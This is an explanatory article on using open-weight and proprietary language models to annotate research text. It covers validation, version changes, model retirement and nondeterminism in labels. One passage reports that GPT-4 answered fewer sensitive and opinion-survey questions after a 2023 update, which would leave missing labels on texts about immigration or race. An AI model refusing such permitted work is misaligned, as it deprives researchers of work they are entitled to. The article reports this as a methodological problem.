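# Open-weight and proprietary language models for research annotation

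## Language models as annotators, and what open-weight means

Text annotation means giving each text in a collection a label from a fixed scheme, so that researchers can analyse the labels as data. Political scientists label party manifestos by policy position, and health researchers label patient notes by diagnosis. Trained people used to do nearly all of this work, and it was slow. The Manifesto Project, which codes the policy content of election programmes, and the Comparative Agendas Project spent decades and millions of dollars on annotation. The Manifesto Project covers more than three million sentences. Benoit et al. (2025) judge both datasets too expensive to replicate.

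In the past few years, many researchers have started using large language models to label text. These programs predict text and can return a label in response to written instructions. For example, a political scientist might use one to label 100,000 sentences from British party manifestos for economic ideology. If she wants other people to be able to check her labels, it matters whether the model is proprietary or open-weight. Proprietary models, such as those behind ChatGPT, run only on services that their owners control or license. Anyone can download an open-weight model, keep it and run it again. A model's weights are the learned numbers that, together with its architecture and tokenizer, determine what it computes.

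### Codebook, prompt and hand labels

Whichever model she picks, she starts from a codebook, the written definitions and decision rules that determine which label a text gets. Benoit, Conway and colleagues (2016), in *Crowd-sourced Text Analysis*, wrote a short one for this material. A coder first sorts each sentence into economic policy, social policy or neither, then places each economic sentence on a five-point scale from very left to very right. They applied it to 18,263 sentences from the Conservative, Labour and Liberal Democrat manifestos for the six general elections from 1987 to 2010.

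To use a language model instead of a human coder, a researcher rewrites the codebook as a prompt, the instructions sent to the model with each text. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, recommend a fixed part that gives the context, the task and the expected form of the answer, and a changing part that contains only the sentence to be annotated.

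She also needs hand labels, assigned by trained people, to judge the model against. Hilbig (2026), in *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs*, suggests starting with 100 to 300 cases from the target task. Fang and colleagues add that these cases must stay out of the prompt and any training data, because a model looks better than it is when tested on examples it has already seen. They also recommend deciding beforehand what level of agreement her analysis requires. Otherwise, she could keep rewording the prompt until it happens to suit the hand-labeled sentences.

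### How a model produces a label

A language model works on tokens, the words, word fragments and punctuation marks into which a tokenizer cuts any text. The vocabulary of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has 50,257 of them, as Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026) note in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*. From the prompt and the sentence the model computes a list of numbers, **h**, and combines it with a learned weight vector **w** for every token in the vocabulary:

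$$P(\text{next token}=t_i \mid \text{input}) = \frac{\exp(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{h})}{\sum_j \exp(\mathbf{w}_j \cdot \mathbf{h})}$$

Fang and colleagues describe this as logistic regression with a very large number of possible outcomes. **h** corresponds to the predictors and **w** to the coefficients, except that the model computes its own predictors from the text. If the scores **w**·**h** for "left", "neutral" and "right" are 1.0, 0.5 and 3.0, and every other token scores too low to matter, the formula gives probabilities of 0.11, 0.07 and 0.82. The temperature setting controls how randomly the software picks a token. At zero, it picks the most probable one, here "right". The software appends that token to the text and repeats the calculation until it picks a stop marker, so a label such as "very right" takes at least two rounds.

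This procedure doesn't restrict the model's reply to the codebook, so a script has to match the generated text to a permitted label. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models on labeling sentences from these same manifestos as economically left or right. The share of outputs that matched no valid label ranged from 0.2 percent for one small Llama model to 16.6 percent for one Qwen model, and was 8.2 percent for GPT-4o. Hilbig used mostly newer models and asked for answers in a structured format, and only 95 of his 147,825 outputs were unusable. He excludes these from his accuracy scores, which is harmless at that rate but would not be at 16 percent.

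An encoder classifier assigns labels without writing text. It converts the whole sentence into a list of numbers, and a small added layer turns those into one probability for each label in the codebook, so it can't return an invalid label. The best-known encoder is BERT, which Google released in 2018. Once the researcher has fixed the random seeds and the computing environment, the same input always gives the same output, as Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026) point out in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*. But the classifier needs labelled training data. Ncib (2025), in *Comparative Insights from 12 Machine Learning Models in Extracting Economic Ideology*, ran both kinds of model on the Benoit sentences and found that trained classifiers did better with 800 to 1,000 labelled texts than with fewer. That is several times the hand labelling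 that Hilbig suggests for checking a generative model.

### Validation, the full corpus and the regression

Before she labels the whole corpus, the political scientist compares the model's labels with the hand labels, in this example for 200 sentences. Each label records whether the sentence is a right-wing economic statement. The counts below are invented.

| | Hand label: right-wing | Hand label: other | Total |
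|---|---|---|---|
| Model label: right-wing | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Model label: other | 10 | 130 | 140 |
| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

Precision is the share of the model's right-wing labels that are correct, here 40 of 60, or 0.67. Recall is the share of truly right-wing sentences that the model labeled right-wing, here 40 of 50, or 0.80. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 / (0.67 + 0.80), or 0.73. Accuracy is higher, at 85 percent, but F1 is preferable when the label of interest is rare, because a program that labeled every sentence "other" would reach 75 percent accuracy without finding any right-wing sentences.

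The same F1 in two studies may reflect rather different performance, partly because F1 depends on how common the label is. If only a tenth of the sentences were right-wing, the same model with the same error rates would have a precision of 0.40 and an F1 of 0.53, so a score from a sample with extra right-wing sentences doesn't apply to the whole corpus. With more than two labels, F1 also depends on how researchers average the scores for each label. Hilbig weights every label equally in tasks where each text gets one of several labels, while Baumann and colleagues give common labels more weight.

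Cohen's kappa measures how far two sets of labels agree beyond what chance would produce, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It is 0.625 for the table above. Kappa is also commonly used to measure agreement between human coders, and the reference labels here are less reliable than one might hope. Benoit and colleagues report 0.93 for their experts' agreement on policy area, using a version of kappa for more than two coders, but that figure is hard to reconcile with their own counts. Six experts coded all 5,444 sentences in the 1987 and 1997 manifestos, and all six agreed on the policy area of only about 35 percent. The published counts give a kappa of roughly 0.46 for whether a sentence concerns economic policy at all. For direction, which was coded in a second round, Benoit and colleagues report 0.56 on a left, neutral or right scale and 0.41 on the full five-point scale.

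So it makes little sense to expect a model to match an expert more closely than a second expert would. The experts' disagreement matters less for whole manifestos. Averaged over all sentences and coders, their economic scores correlated at 0.91 with independent expert surveys of the parties' positions.

If the validation score reaches her target, the political scientist runs the unchanged prompt over all 100,000 sentences. Then comes the downstream analysis, the statistical work that uses the labels as a variable. To test whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones, a hypothesis that Baumann and colleagues use as an example, she can fit a logistic regression:

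$$\text{logit}\,P(y=1) = \alpha + \beta x$$

Here *y* is 1 when the label is right-wing and *x* is 1 when the sentence comes from a Conservative manifesto. A positive β means the odds of a right-wing statement are higher in Conservative manifestos. Labelling errors directly affect β. Baumann and colleagues found that even the strongest models they tested led to a wrong conclusion for about 31 percent of hypotheses.

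### Degrees of openness

Anyone who wants to check β has to be able to reproduce the labels. The political scientist can publish her sentences, codebook and prompt as files, but whether she can share the model depends on how much of it the developer has released.

| Access | What the researcher can do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Chat product | Type text into a web page and read the reply | ChatGPT in a browser |
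| API | Send texts from a program, name a model version and adjust some settings | GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Open weights | Download the model, store it, run it again and read off its token probabilities | Gemma 4, Qwen3, Llama |
| Fully open | All of the above, and study or repeat the training | Pythia, OLMo, Apertus |

An API lets a program send text to a model on someone else's computers and get output back. It gives a researcher more control than a chat page does, and providers often offer snapshots, which are dated versions that they promise to keep fixed until retirement, but the weights stay with the company. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, define a closed model as a system that takes in text, processes it by a hidden procedure and outputs text. That procedure may include filters and extra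 instructions as well as the language model. For an open-weight model, they require the complete weights and tokenizer, a full account of the architecture, and enough code to compute the probability distribution for any input.

That list does not include training data. OpenAI's gpt-oss models of August 2025 are open-weight, yet Stoltz and colleagues report that the documentation describes the training text only as "trillions of tokens" with an emphasis on science, coding and general knowledge. Many people call such models "open source", but the label is contested. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, requires that anyone may use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose, and Meta's licence for Llama restricts some uses. A model's licence also determines whether a political scientist may deposit a copy of it with her data.

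A fully open model comes with its training data, training code and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages of training. EleutherAI, a non-profit group, set the pattern in 2023 with Pythia, 16 models trained on the same data in the same order. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which says that "Open weights alone aren't enough", followed with the OLMo series. According to *Olmo 3*, a post in the Interconnects newsletter, the 2025 version came with its full training data, code, intermediate checkpoints and training logs. These materials can later become unavailable. EleutherAI no longer offers direct downloads of the Pile, the 825-gibibyte text collection used to train Pythia, because of copyright problems, though the models are still available.

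### Where the model runs

How open a model is and where it runs are separate matters, but discussions of reproducibility often treat them as one. A proprietary model runs on its owner's computers or those of a company the owner licenses. An open-weight model can run in at least four kinds of places.

- **The researcher's own machine.** Hilbig ran five open-weight models on one MacBook with 32 GB of memory, using Ollama, a free program for running downloaded models.
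- **A rented GPU.** She hires a graphics processor from a cloud company and installs the model herself. A university computing cluster works in much the same way.
- **One hosting company.** The company runs the open weights and sells access through an API. She sends text and gets labels back, just as with a proprietary model.
- **A routing service.** It passes each request on to one of several hosting companies, and unless she specifies a host, she may not know which of them produced a given label.

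Researchers can use Olmo 3 through a web page that Ai2 runs, through the routing service OpenRouter, or by downloading the weights, which are available for every checkpoint (InfoQ, 2025). The weights are public in each case, but only researchers who run the downloaded model themselves control the software, hardware and numerical precision, all of which can alter the labels.

Hilbig compares five "local" models, which are small enough to run on a laptop, with four "commercial API" models, which companies host. This comparison overlaps with open-weight versus proprietary but isn't the same, since his API group includes DeepSeek V4 Pro, from a model family that Stoltz and colleagues list as open-weight.

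### Reproducibility and robustness

Reproducibility means getting the same result from the same data, prompt and model. Robustness means reaching the same conclusion from the same data with a different reasonable model or prompt. In the manifesto study, the labels are reproducible if a colleague reruns the same model and prompt on the same 100,000 sentences and gets the same labels. The finding is robust if β stays positive when she uses another model or rewords the prompt.

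A study can be reproducible without being robust, or the reverse. A frozen model that applies "right-wing" in a skewed way will return the same skewed β on every run. If a provider has retired the original model, nobody can regenerate the labels, but the result may still be robust if several other models also place the Conservatives to the right of Labour. Downloadable weights help directly with reproducibility but much less with robustness, which requires trying several models, open-weight or proprietary.

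The literature does not use these terms consistently. In an influential 2024 paper on language models and replication, Barrie, Palmer and Spirling use "replicability" for getting the same results from the same data, code and model, which is reproducibility as defined above. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera later follow that usage and keep "reproducibility" for getting similar findings from the same model on new data. Benoit and colleagues called their crowd-sourced labels reproducible because anyone could cheaply repeat the procedure with new workers and expect much the same party positions. Since no one could recruit the identical workers twice, their claim is closer to robustness as defined above.

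### Which models annotation studies use

Most of the published evidence concerns proprietary models. Baumann and colleagues searched five databases for work on language models as annotators in the social sciences, found 1,592 papers and narrowed them to 93. GPT models appear in over 80 percent of these, and open-weight families such as Llama and Qwen appear less often. Of the 93 papers, 85 recommend using language models for annotation, at least under some conditions, and 48 of those disregard model validation.

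The 93 papers benchmark models or advise on their use, so the count reflects the models that methodologists tested, and applied researchers may have chosen differently. The search also ended in March 2025, and Baumann and colleagues dropped papers with fewer than three citations a year, which probably favours work on the models that became popular first. Still, Michaelov and colleagues cite several other surveys that also find closed models are common in research and, in many cases, becoming more common.

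## Version changes and model retirement

Most annotation studies use proprietary models, so their labels depend on companies that revise and withdraw models for commercial reasons. Researchers can lose the model they used if the company retires it or changes its behaviour under the same name. A change in behaviour is harder to notice because the old script still runs and returns labels.

### Floating names and dated snapshots

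A study's exposure to version changes depends first on the model name in its script. A floating name, such as "gpt-4o" or anything ending in "latest", points to whichever version the provider currently chooses, while a snapshot name points to one dated version. OpenAI released three dated versions of GPT-4o between May and November 2024, and Michaelov and colleagues warn that the default may change with each release. The same script using "gpt-4o" could therefore have run different models in June and December of that year.

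Chat products give even less control. According to Michaelov and colleagues, OpenAI changes ChatGPT regularly, does not always release changes to all users at once and, at least in the past, did not always announce them. Some chat products also adapt to a user's earlier conversations. As a result, two researchers who enter the same sentence on the same day may be using different systems.

To see how a version change can affect a finding, suppose the political scientist sends the Conservative manifestos to a floating name in May and the Labour ones in July, and the provider switches versions in June. Suppose also that a quarter of the sentences in each party's manifestos are truly right-wing, so the correct β is zero. The old version makes the same errors as the model in the earlier validation example, and the new one is less likely to label a sentence right-wing. These figures are also invented.

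| | Old version, Conservative sentences | New version, Labour sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Truly right-wing | 25% | 25% |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Other sentences wrongly labelled right-wing | 13.3% | 4% |
| All sentences labelled right-wing | 30% | 18% |
| Accuracy | 85% | 87% |
| F1 | 0.73 | 0.70 |

She would compute

$$\beta = \ln\frac{0.30}{0.70} - \ln\frac{0.18}{0.82} \approx 0.67$$

which makes the odds of a right-wing statement look almost twice as high in Conservative manifestos. The whole difference comes from the switch. Checking the new version against hand labels would probably not have alarmed her, because its F1 is nearly the same and its accuracy is slightly higher. Had she sent the sentences in random order, both parties would have had the same mix of versions and the false difference would have disappeared, although she still could not have regenerated the labels.

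A snapshot protects her from this accident as long as the provider keeps it fixed, which she can't confirm from outside. Fang and colleagues point out that many commercial providers do not fully document updates to the systems behind their APIs. She can run a partial check by setting aside a few hundred sentences, resending them every month and comparing the new labels with the stored ones. Identical runs can differ by chance, so she would first need to know how much disagreement is normal. Even then, the check would show that something had changed, but not what.

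Performance may also vary over much shorter periods. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026), researchers gave GPT-4o the same multiple-choice physics problem for about three months, ten times at each sampling point. Daily and weekly cycles accounted for about 20 percent of the variance in average performance, and the gap between peak and trough was about 14 percent of the full scale. The researchers suspect that the provider handles heavy traffic in ways that affect the answers, but their design can't establish the cause.

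This is weak evidence about labelling because it concerns one physics problem and has only ten answers per point. If a model gets half its answers right, the average of ten has a standard error of about 16 percentage points. As a next test, the researchers propose comparing the hosted model with one on a local machine that no one else is using. They think the concern extends to automated annotation. If it does, a researcher who labels one party's manifestos at midday and the other's overnight is taking a small version of the risk in the table.

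### GPT-4 between March and June 2023

In the best-known study of changes in model behaviour, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on several tasks. When the task was to decide whether a number is prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6 percent in March to 2.4 percent in June, while GPT-3.5's improved sharply. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had got worse.

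Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor noticed that every number in the test was prime, so a model could score almost perfectly by always answering "prime". When they tried composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 still nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". In their view, neither version was working out the answer, and OpenAI's further training had only changed the model's usual guess. They distinguish a model's capability, meaning what it can do when prompted well, from its behaviour, meaning how it responds to a particular prompt. They argued that the test had shown a change in behaviour but no loss of capability.

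Chen and co-authors later added 500 composite numbers, and accuracy still fell from 84 percent for the March version to 51 percent for the June version. A model that always gave the same answer would score about 50 percent on that set, which is consistent with the June result. The March score is harder to reconcile with the claim that the earlier version was only guessing. Chen and co-authors attribute part of the drop to the June version being less likely to follow an instruction to reason step by step.

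For annotation, it makes little difference who is right. Someone building an application can respond to changed behaviour by rewriting the prompt, and if the capability is intact, the application will work again. But a replicator who rewrites the prompt is no longer repeating the original procedure. The original researcher can't simply rewrite it either, because she validated one combination of model and prompt against her hand labels and can't be certain the score holds for the new combination. In the invented manifesto example, the second version was more accurate, and the change still produced a false finding.

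Chen and co-authors also found that GPT-4 answered fewer sensitive and opinion-survey questions in June. In an annotation project, such refusals would produce missing labels, probably concentrated in texts about immigration, race or violence, which are often the texts a political scientist most wants to study.

### The same labelling task over several months

Primality testing is very different from labelling manifestos. Barrie, Palmer and Spirling studied a much closer case by repeatedly running actual labelling tasks over several months, with language models and with crowd workers. They also repeated a task many times with the same model and averaged the output, and they ran the same task on different models and versions.

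In their 2026 chapter, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera summarise results showing that labels from the language models generally varied more from round to round than labels from the crowd workers. The exception was a Llama model that Barrie and co-authors had installed on their own machine, and its labels varied less than the crowd workers' labels. Where a model's labels varied, the variation was large enough to affect the estimates and statistical significance in the downstream analysis.

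Barrie and co-authors conclude that proprietary models fail two tests of a coding method. The first is whether someone else can regenerate the results exactly, and the second is whether the results can be reproduced without access to one particular system. A traditional study with published data and code passes the first test, provided the replicator can recreate the computing environment. Crowd-sourcing fails the first but passes the second, because different crowds arrive at similar averages.

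Timoneda and Vallejo Vera agree with most of this but object to the comparison with people. The experiment measured variation across several different models but only within a single pool of crowd workers, and one pool will naturally look steadier than a set of distinct models. A fairer test would compare several models with several pools, perhaps with three new research assistants every month or with assistants the researchers had trained themselves. Nobody knows whether people would still look steadier in that test.

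The objection is good, but it weakens only the contrast between machines and people. The gap between the local Llama and the other models remains, and Timoneda and Vallejo Vera take it as a sign that the problem may lie more with proprietary models than with language models in general. Their evidence comes from one installation of one model family. The gap is also to be expected, since the weights on the researchers' own disk could not change between rounds.

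### The withdrawal of Codex

When a provider retires a model, requests to it stop working, so users know that something has changed. An early case that alarmed researchers was Codex, an OpenAI model for writing computer code. (OpenAI has since given the same name to a coding agent.) In March 2023, OpenAI announced that it would stop supporting Codex three days later.

In AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, Kapoor and Narayanan counted 96 computer-science preprints that mentioned Codex in their abstracts, which they thought was an undercount. OpenAI told users to move from Codex to GPT-3.5, although GPT-3.5 performed worse in some settings. After complaints, OpenAI let researchers apply for continued access, but only for "a limited period of time". It did not make clear who qualified or how long approval would take.

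Kapoor and Narayanan's central argument also applies to annotation. If a replicator runs a newer model and gets a different result, the cause may be the change of model or a mistake in the original paper, and the replicator can't tell which without the original model. Snapshots offered little help at the time because OpenAI kept them for only three months.

### How long models last after publication

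The largest count so far of the damage from model retirement comes from medicine. In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) searched PubMed for research articles from 2022 to March 2026 that applied a named language model to a biomedical task. They looked up the release and retirement dates of the 50 most common models. This left 5,242 papers and 8,931 mentions, with each model a paper used counted as one mention.

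Commercial models made up 77.7 percent of the mentions and open-weight models 12.2 percent. The rest were consumer products, such as Microsoft Copilot, that have no versions to track. In 42 percent of mentions, the provider had retired the model by the time the paper came out or was due to retire it within two years. The median gap between publication and retirement was 538 days.

The table lists selected models and the retirement dates that Wolfrath and colleagues compiled in July 2026. A negative gap means that the average paper appeared after the model was retired.

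| Model | Papers | Retirement date | Average days from publication to retirement | Papers published after retirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2,466 | 23 October 2026 | 660 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1,302 | None announced | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1,256 | 23 October 2026 | 708 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 172 | 28 October 2025 | 98 | 57 |
| GPT-5 | 170 | 11 December 2026 | 345 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 101 | 24 September 2025 | 58 | 43 |
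| Claude Opus 3 | 70 | 5 January 2026 | 255 | 9 |
| GPT-3 | 63 | 4 January 2024 | −37 | 32 |

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.5 in June 2024 and retired it 16 months later. Of the 172 papers that used it, 57 (33.1 percent) came out after its retirement. A team that labelled its data in early 2025, wrote up the results over the summer and spent a few months in peer review would have published in the winter, when readers could no longer run the model. If a referee had asked in November for another labelling run with the model, the team could not have done it. The count will rise, because the search stopped five months after the retirement and papers take longer than that to be published.

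OpenAI released the original GPT-5 in August 2025 and plans to retire it on 11 December 2026. Wolfrath and colleagues report 182 citing papers in their text and 170 in their table. All of them fall into the two-year risk group because the model lasts only 16 months, which puts every paper that uses it within two years of its retirement. The average gap to retirement, 345 days, is more informative. OpenAI also plans to retire GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and the reasoning model o1 on 23 October 2026. Those four account for about 44 percent of all the mentions in the study.

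The 42 percent figure could be too low. Wolfrath and colleagues could not count GPT-4o, the second most used model, as at risk because OpenAI had not announced a retirement date for it. If OpenAI retired it soon, the share could rise to as much as 56 percent. The researchers also excluded papers that named only "ChatGPT" or "Claude", which are the hardest to repeat. They matched retirement dates to the model names in abstracts, so a team that used an early snapshot may have lost it sooner than the table suggests. They also treated every model still in service as unchanged, though they acknowledged that providers can change a model without saying so.

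However, these papers use language models for many kinds of biomedical work, including diagnosis, patient communication and medical education, and Wolfrath and colleagues did not separate out annotation. Many of the papers study the model itself, so their findings may be of little interest once nobody can use it. When researchers instead use a model to annotate data, the labels remain usable after the model is retired, provided the researchers saved them.

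Wolfrath and colleagues used a language model for their own annotation. A GPT-4o snapshot dated 6 August 2024 extracted model names from 61,077 abstracts. People checked 50 of the papers and found an accuracy of 96.2 percent, and most of the errors were missed names. Once OpenAI retires that snapshot, nobody will be able to rerun the extraction.

### What a retired annotator leaves behind

If the provider retires the model after the political scientist has published her 100,000 sentences with their labels, a colleague can still rerun her regression and get the same β. He can also hand-code a fresh sample of the sentences to measure how often the labels were wrong, and label the whole set with another model to see whether the finding is robust.

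But he can't confirm that her prompt produced those labels, or find out whether a small change in wording would have reversed them. If he wants to add the manifestos of a later election, he has to label them with a different model, and any jump between the old and new elections may come from the change of annotator. That matters for datasets like the Manifesto Project, which grow with every election. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera propose a looser test that counts a replication as successful when repeated runs recover the same distribution of results. This is a sensible standard for models that vary from run to run, but he can't apply it because he can no longer run the retired model.

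Projects can lose human coders as well as models. Cheng, Mayya and Sedoc (2024) argue in *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* that a project can recruit its coders again or train new ones from the same guidelines, whereas a retired model is permanently unavailable and its successor may not behave like it. They perhaps make replacing coders sound easier than it is, since, as Timoneda and Vallejo Vera remark, even the same coder would probably label some texts differently a year later. Still, a written codebook and a training procedure can be passed on to new coders, while a prompt adjusted to suit one model may not work as well with the next.

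### What providers promise

Providers now give more notice before retiring models than OpenAI did in March 2023. Wolfrath and colleagues checked the retirement schedules on 17 July 2026 and found GPT-5's December retirement date already listed, so users had at least 147 days' notice. Anthropic's developer documentation has promised at least 60 days' notice before a publicly released model is retired. Snapshots also last longer. They once typically lasted three months, but the GPT-4o version that Wolfrath and colleagues used was still working in 2026, well over a year after its release.

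Sixty days' notice of a model's retirement is enough for a researcher to finish a labelling run, save every output and perhaps label the corpus again with a second model for comparison. It is little help for a paper still under review, and a reader who finds the paper two years later cannot rerun the labelling with the retired model.

In November 2025, Anthropic went further and committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. That removes the danger of losing a model forever, and in principle the company could make an old one available again. But the commitment does not give outsiders the weights or oblige Anthropic to run a retired model on request. Researchers replicating a study would still depend on the company's permission, much as they did under the Codex access programme.

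According to Michaelov and colleagues, a provider that wanted to solve the problem would have to let users choose an exact version, commit to keeping old versions available for a reasonable period, and give some assurance that both promises hold. They know of no provider that does all this. Snapshots partly meet the first condition. Retirement schedules conflict with the second, since a median of 538 days after publication is short when researchers return to papers for decades. The third may be the hardest to meet, because a company can't easily prove that a hidden model is unchanged.

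A downloaded open-weight model meets the first two conditions without relying on anyone's promise. The version is fixed because the researcher has the file, and it stays available for as long as someone keeps a copy. This protection covers only the downloaded copy. A company that hosts open weights can replace or drop a model just as the owner of a proprietary model can, although the researcher can then move to another host or run it herself. Developers can also update or remove the files in a public repository. Michaelov and colleagues therefore advise recording where and when the model was downloaded, and storing a copy to share if the licence allows. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera would add a permanent identifier for the archived version, since repositories may change or disappear.

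A researcher who prefers a proprietary model can still prepare for its retirement. Cheng and colleagues suggest choosing an open-weight backup while the original is available, so that the researcher can compare the two on the same texts. After the provider withdraws the original, she can compare the backup only with the original's saved labels.

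## Why the same model can return different labels

A model can give the same sentence different labels even when nobody has updated it. To prevent this, researchers usually set the temperature to zero, which removes the deliberate randomness in how the model picks its output. But the probabilities it computes can still shift slightly between runs, which can change the label when two labels are nearly tied.

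### How rounding can change a label

For the sentence in the earlier example, "right" scored 3.0 and "left" scored 1.0, so no small error could have changed the label. On a vaguer sentence, such as a promise to back hard-working families, "right" and "neutral" might score almost the same, and the label would then depend on the last digits of each score.

Those digits aren't fully reliable because computers round. A computer keeps a limited number of significant digits and rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) includes an extreme example, in which 1e20 stands for a 1 followed by 20 zeros:

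```
(0.1 + 1e20) - 1e20  =  0
0.1 + (1e20 - 1e20)  =  0.1
```

In the upper sum, the computer rounds away the 0.1 when adding it to such a large number. In the lower sum, the large numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 remains.

The order in which a computer adds numbers can change a label, because the computer rounds each intermediate sum. Suppose it keeps three significant digits, "neutral" scores 12.4, and the score for "right" is the sum of 12.3 and five contributions of 0.04. If the computer adds the contributions to 12.3 one at a time, each sum of 12.34 rounds back to 12.3, so the label is "neutral". If it adds the contributions together first, they make 0.2, the total is 12.5, and the label is "right". Real models add thousands of terms at each step, often in 16-bit numbers that keep only about three digits.

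Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, showed that the order varies mostly because the server's batch size changes. A batch is a group of requests that a server processes together to save time, and the software splits up the additions differently for batches of different sizes. Many people have assumed instead that the order varies because a graphics processor (GPU) performs many additions at once and combines them in whatever order they finish. This is mostly wrong for language models. The lab's researchers ran the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same numbers every time. On a public service, the other requests in a batch come from strangers, and their number changes with demand. The political scientist can therefore send the same sentence twice and get slightly different scores because more people were using the service the second time.

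Heavy traffic can affect a model's answers by changing the batch size, but this would not by itself explain the daily and weekly cycles in GPT-4o's performance in the physics-problem study described earlier. A different batch size only changes the rounding, which gives no reason for answers to get worse at particular times of day.

### A thousand identical requests

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, 1,000 times at temperature zero. It received 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Because the model computes each new token from the text so far, one different word usually leads to others.

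To fix this, the lab rewrote the routines that add up numbers so that they split the work the same way whatever the batch size. With these batch-invariant routines, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the routines are slower. In a separate test with the smaller Qwen3-8B, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds after some improvement. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode built on the same work in SGLang, a widely used inference engine, so researchers who run their own models no longer have to write such routines themselves.

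These answers were 1,000 tokens long, while a label such as "very right" takes only two or three, so a rounding difference has far fewer chances to change the label. Reasoning models may not have this advantage because they write many tokens of reasoning before they answer, and a difference anywhere in that reasoning can lead to another label.

Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic*, tested whether labels varied when the same prompt was repeated. Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model, judged whether public documents about blood glucose meters met a stated requirement, returning "Satisfied", "Not satisfied" or "Cannot determine" with a reason and quotations. Suzuki ran the model on a single server and had eight programs send it 70 prompts at the same time, repeating each prompt five times. With batch-invariant routines,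 the outputs for each prompt were identical across repeats. Without them, the full output varied on 58 of the 70 prompts and the label on five. The routines lengthened the run by 18 percent, much less than in the 2025 test.

About 7 percent of the labels were unstable even though the machine, the model and everything else stayed the same. These prompts were much harder than a manifesto sentence because they contained whole documents, from 12,000 to 500,000 characters long, and the model had to find the relevant passage as well as judge it. A sentence-labelling task would probably show less variation, though an ambiguous codebook could increase it.

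### Temperature zero on proprietary services

Researchers often can't run a proprietary model at temperature zero. Suzuki sent the same 70 prompts to seven proprietary models, each through two routes, such as OpenAI's own API and Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Eight of these 14 combinations rejected a temperature of zero and ran at their default setting. Four, all with Google models, accepted the setting but, according to Google's documentation, ignore it. The remaining two, both with Claude Haiku 4.5, ran at temperature zero.

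The table gives a selection of the results for one day, with five runs of each prompt.

| Model | Route | Prompts with a changed label (of 70) | Prompts with any change in the output (of 70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, batch-invariant | Suzuki's own server | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini API | 0 | 14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Amazon Bedrock | 0 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude API | 4 | 31 |
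| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI API | 6 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude API | 11 | 70 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Azure | 18 | 70 |

Over two days, 12 of the 14 combinations changed at least one label. The zeros in the table are limited evidence of stability, because a label with a fairly high chance of changing can still come out the same five times in a row. Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, gave each prompt the same label in all five runs on each day, but one or two prompts got a different label on the second day, which testing on a single day would have missed.

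Suzuki also set reasoning to its lowest level on the eight combinations that allowed it, and the number of prompts with a changed label rose in seven of them. Long reasoning may still make labels less stable through rounding, but this test can't isolate that effect because all eight combinations either sampled at random or ignored the temperature setting. With random sampling, reasoning may steady the final answer.

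*Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models* (2026) expresses the randomness that remains when temperature is set to zero as the temperature that would produce an equivalent amount. This number could help researchers compare hosts, but it wouldn't make any host's output repeatable. Coqueret, Llull and colleagues (2026), in *Randomness In Large Language Models*, conclude that exact reproduction is generally impossible through proprietary APIs. Besides sampling, rounding and silent updates, they point out that some large models send each token through only some of their internal sub-networks, and that this selection can vary.

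### Open-weight models through a routing service

The usual advice to researchers who want repeatable labels is to choose an open-weight model and set the temperature to zero. Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026), in *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, tested that advice on the same kind of text as the political scientist's. They classified sentences from British manifestos by ideology, 100 times per sentence, using eight models through OpenRouter, which passed the requests to 33 hosts. They also ran five model configurations on their own hardware, for a total of about a million classifications. Barrie also co-wrote the repeated-labelling study described earlier.

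None of the eight models was fully repeatable through OpenRouter, where 26 to 92 percent of sentences received the same label all 100 times, depending on the model. On local hardware, the same task was perfectly reproducible at temperature zero. The local runs covered five configurations, so some of the models were not run locally, but the contrast is too large for that to explain it.

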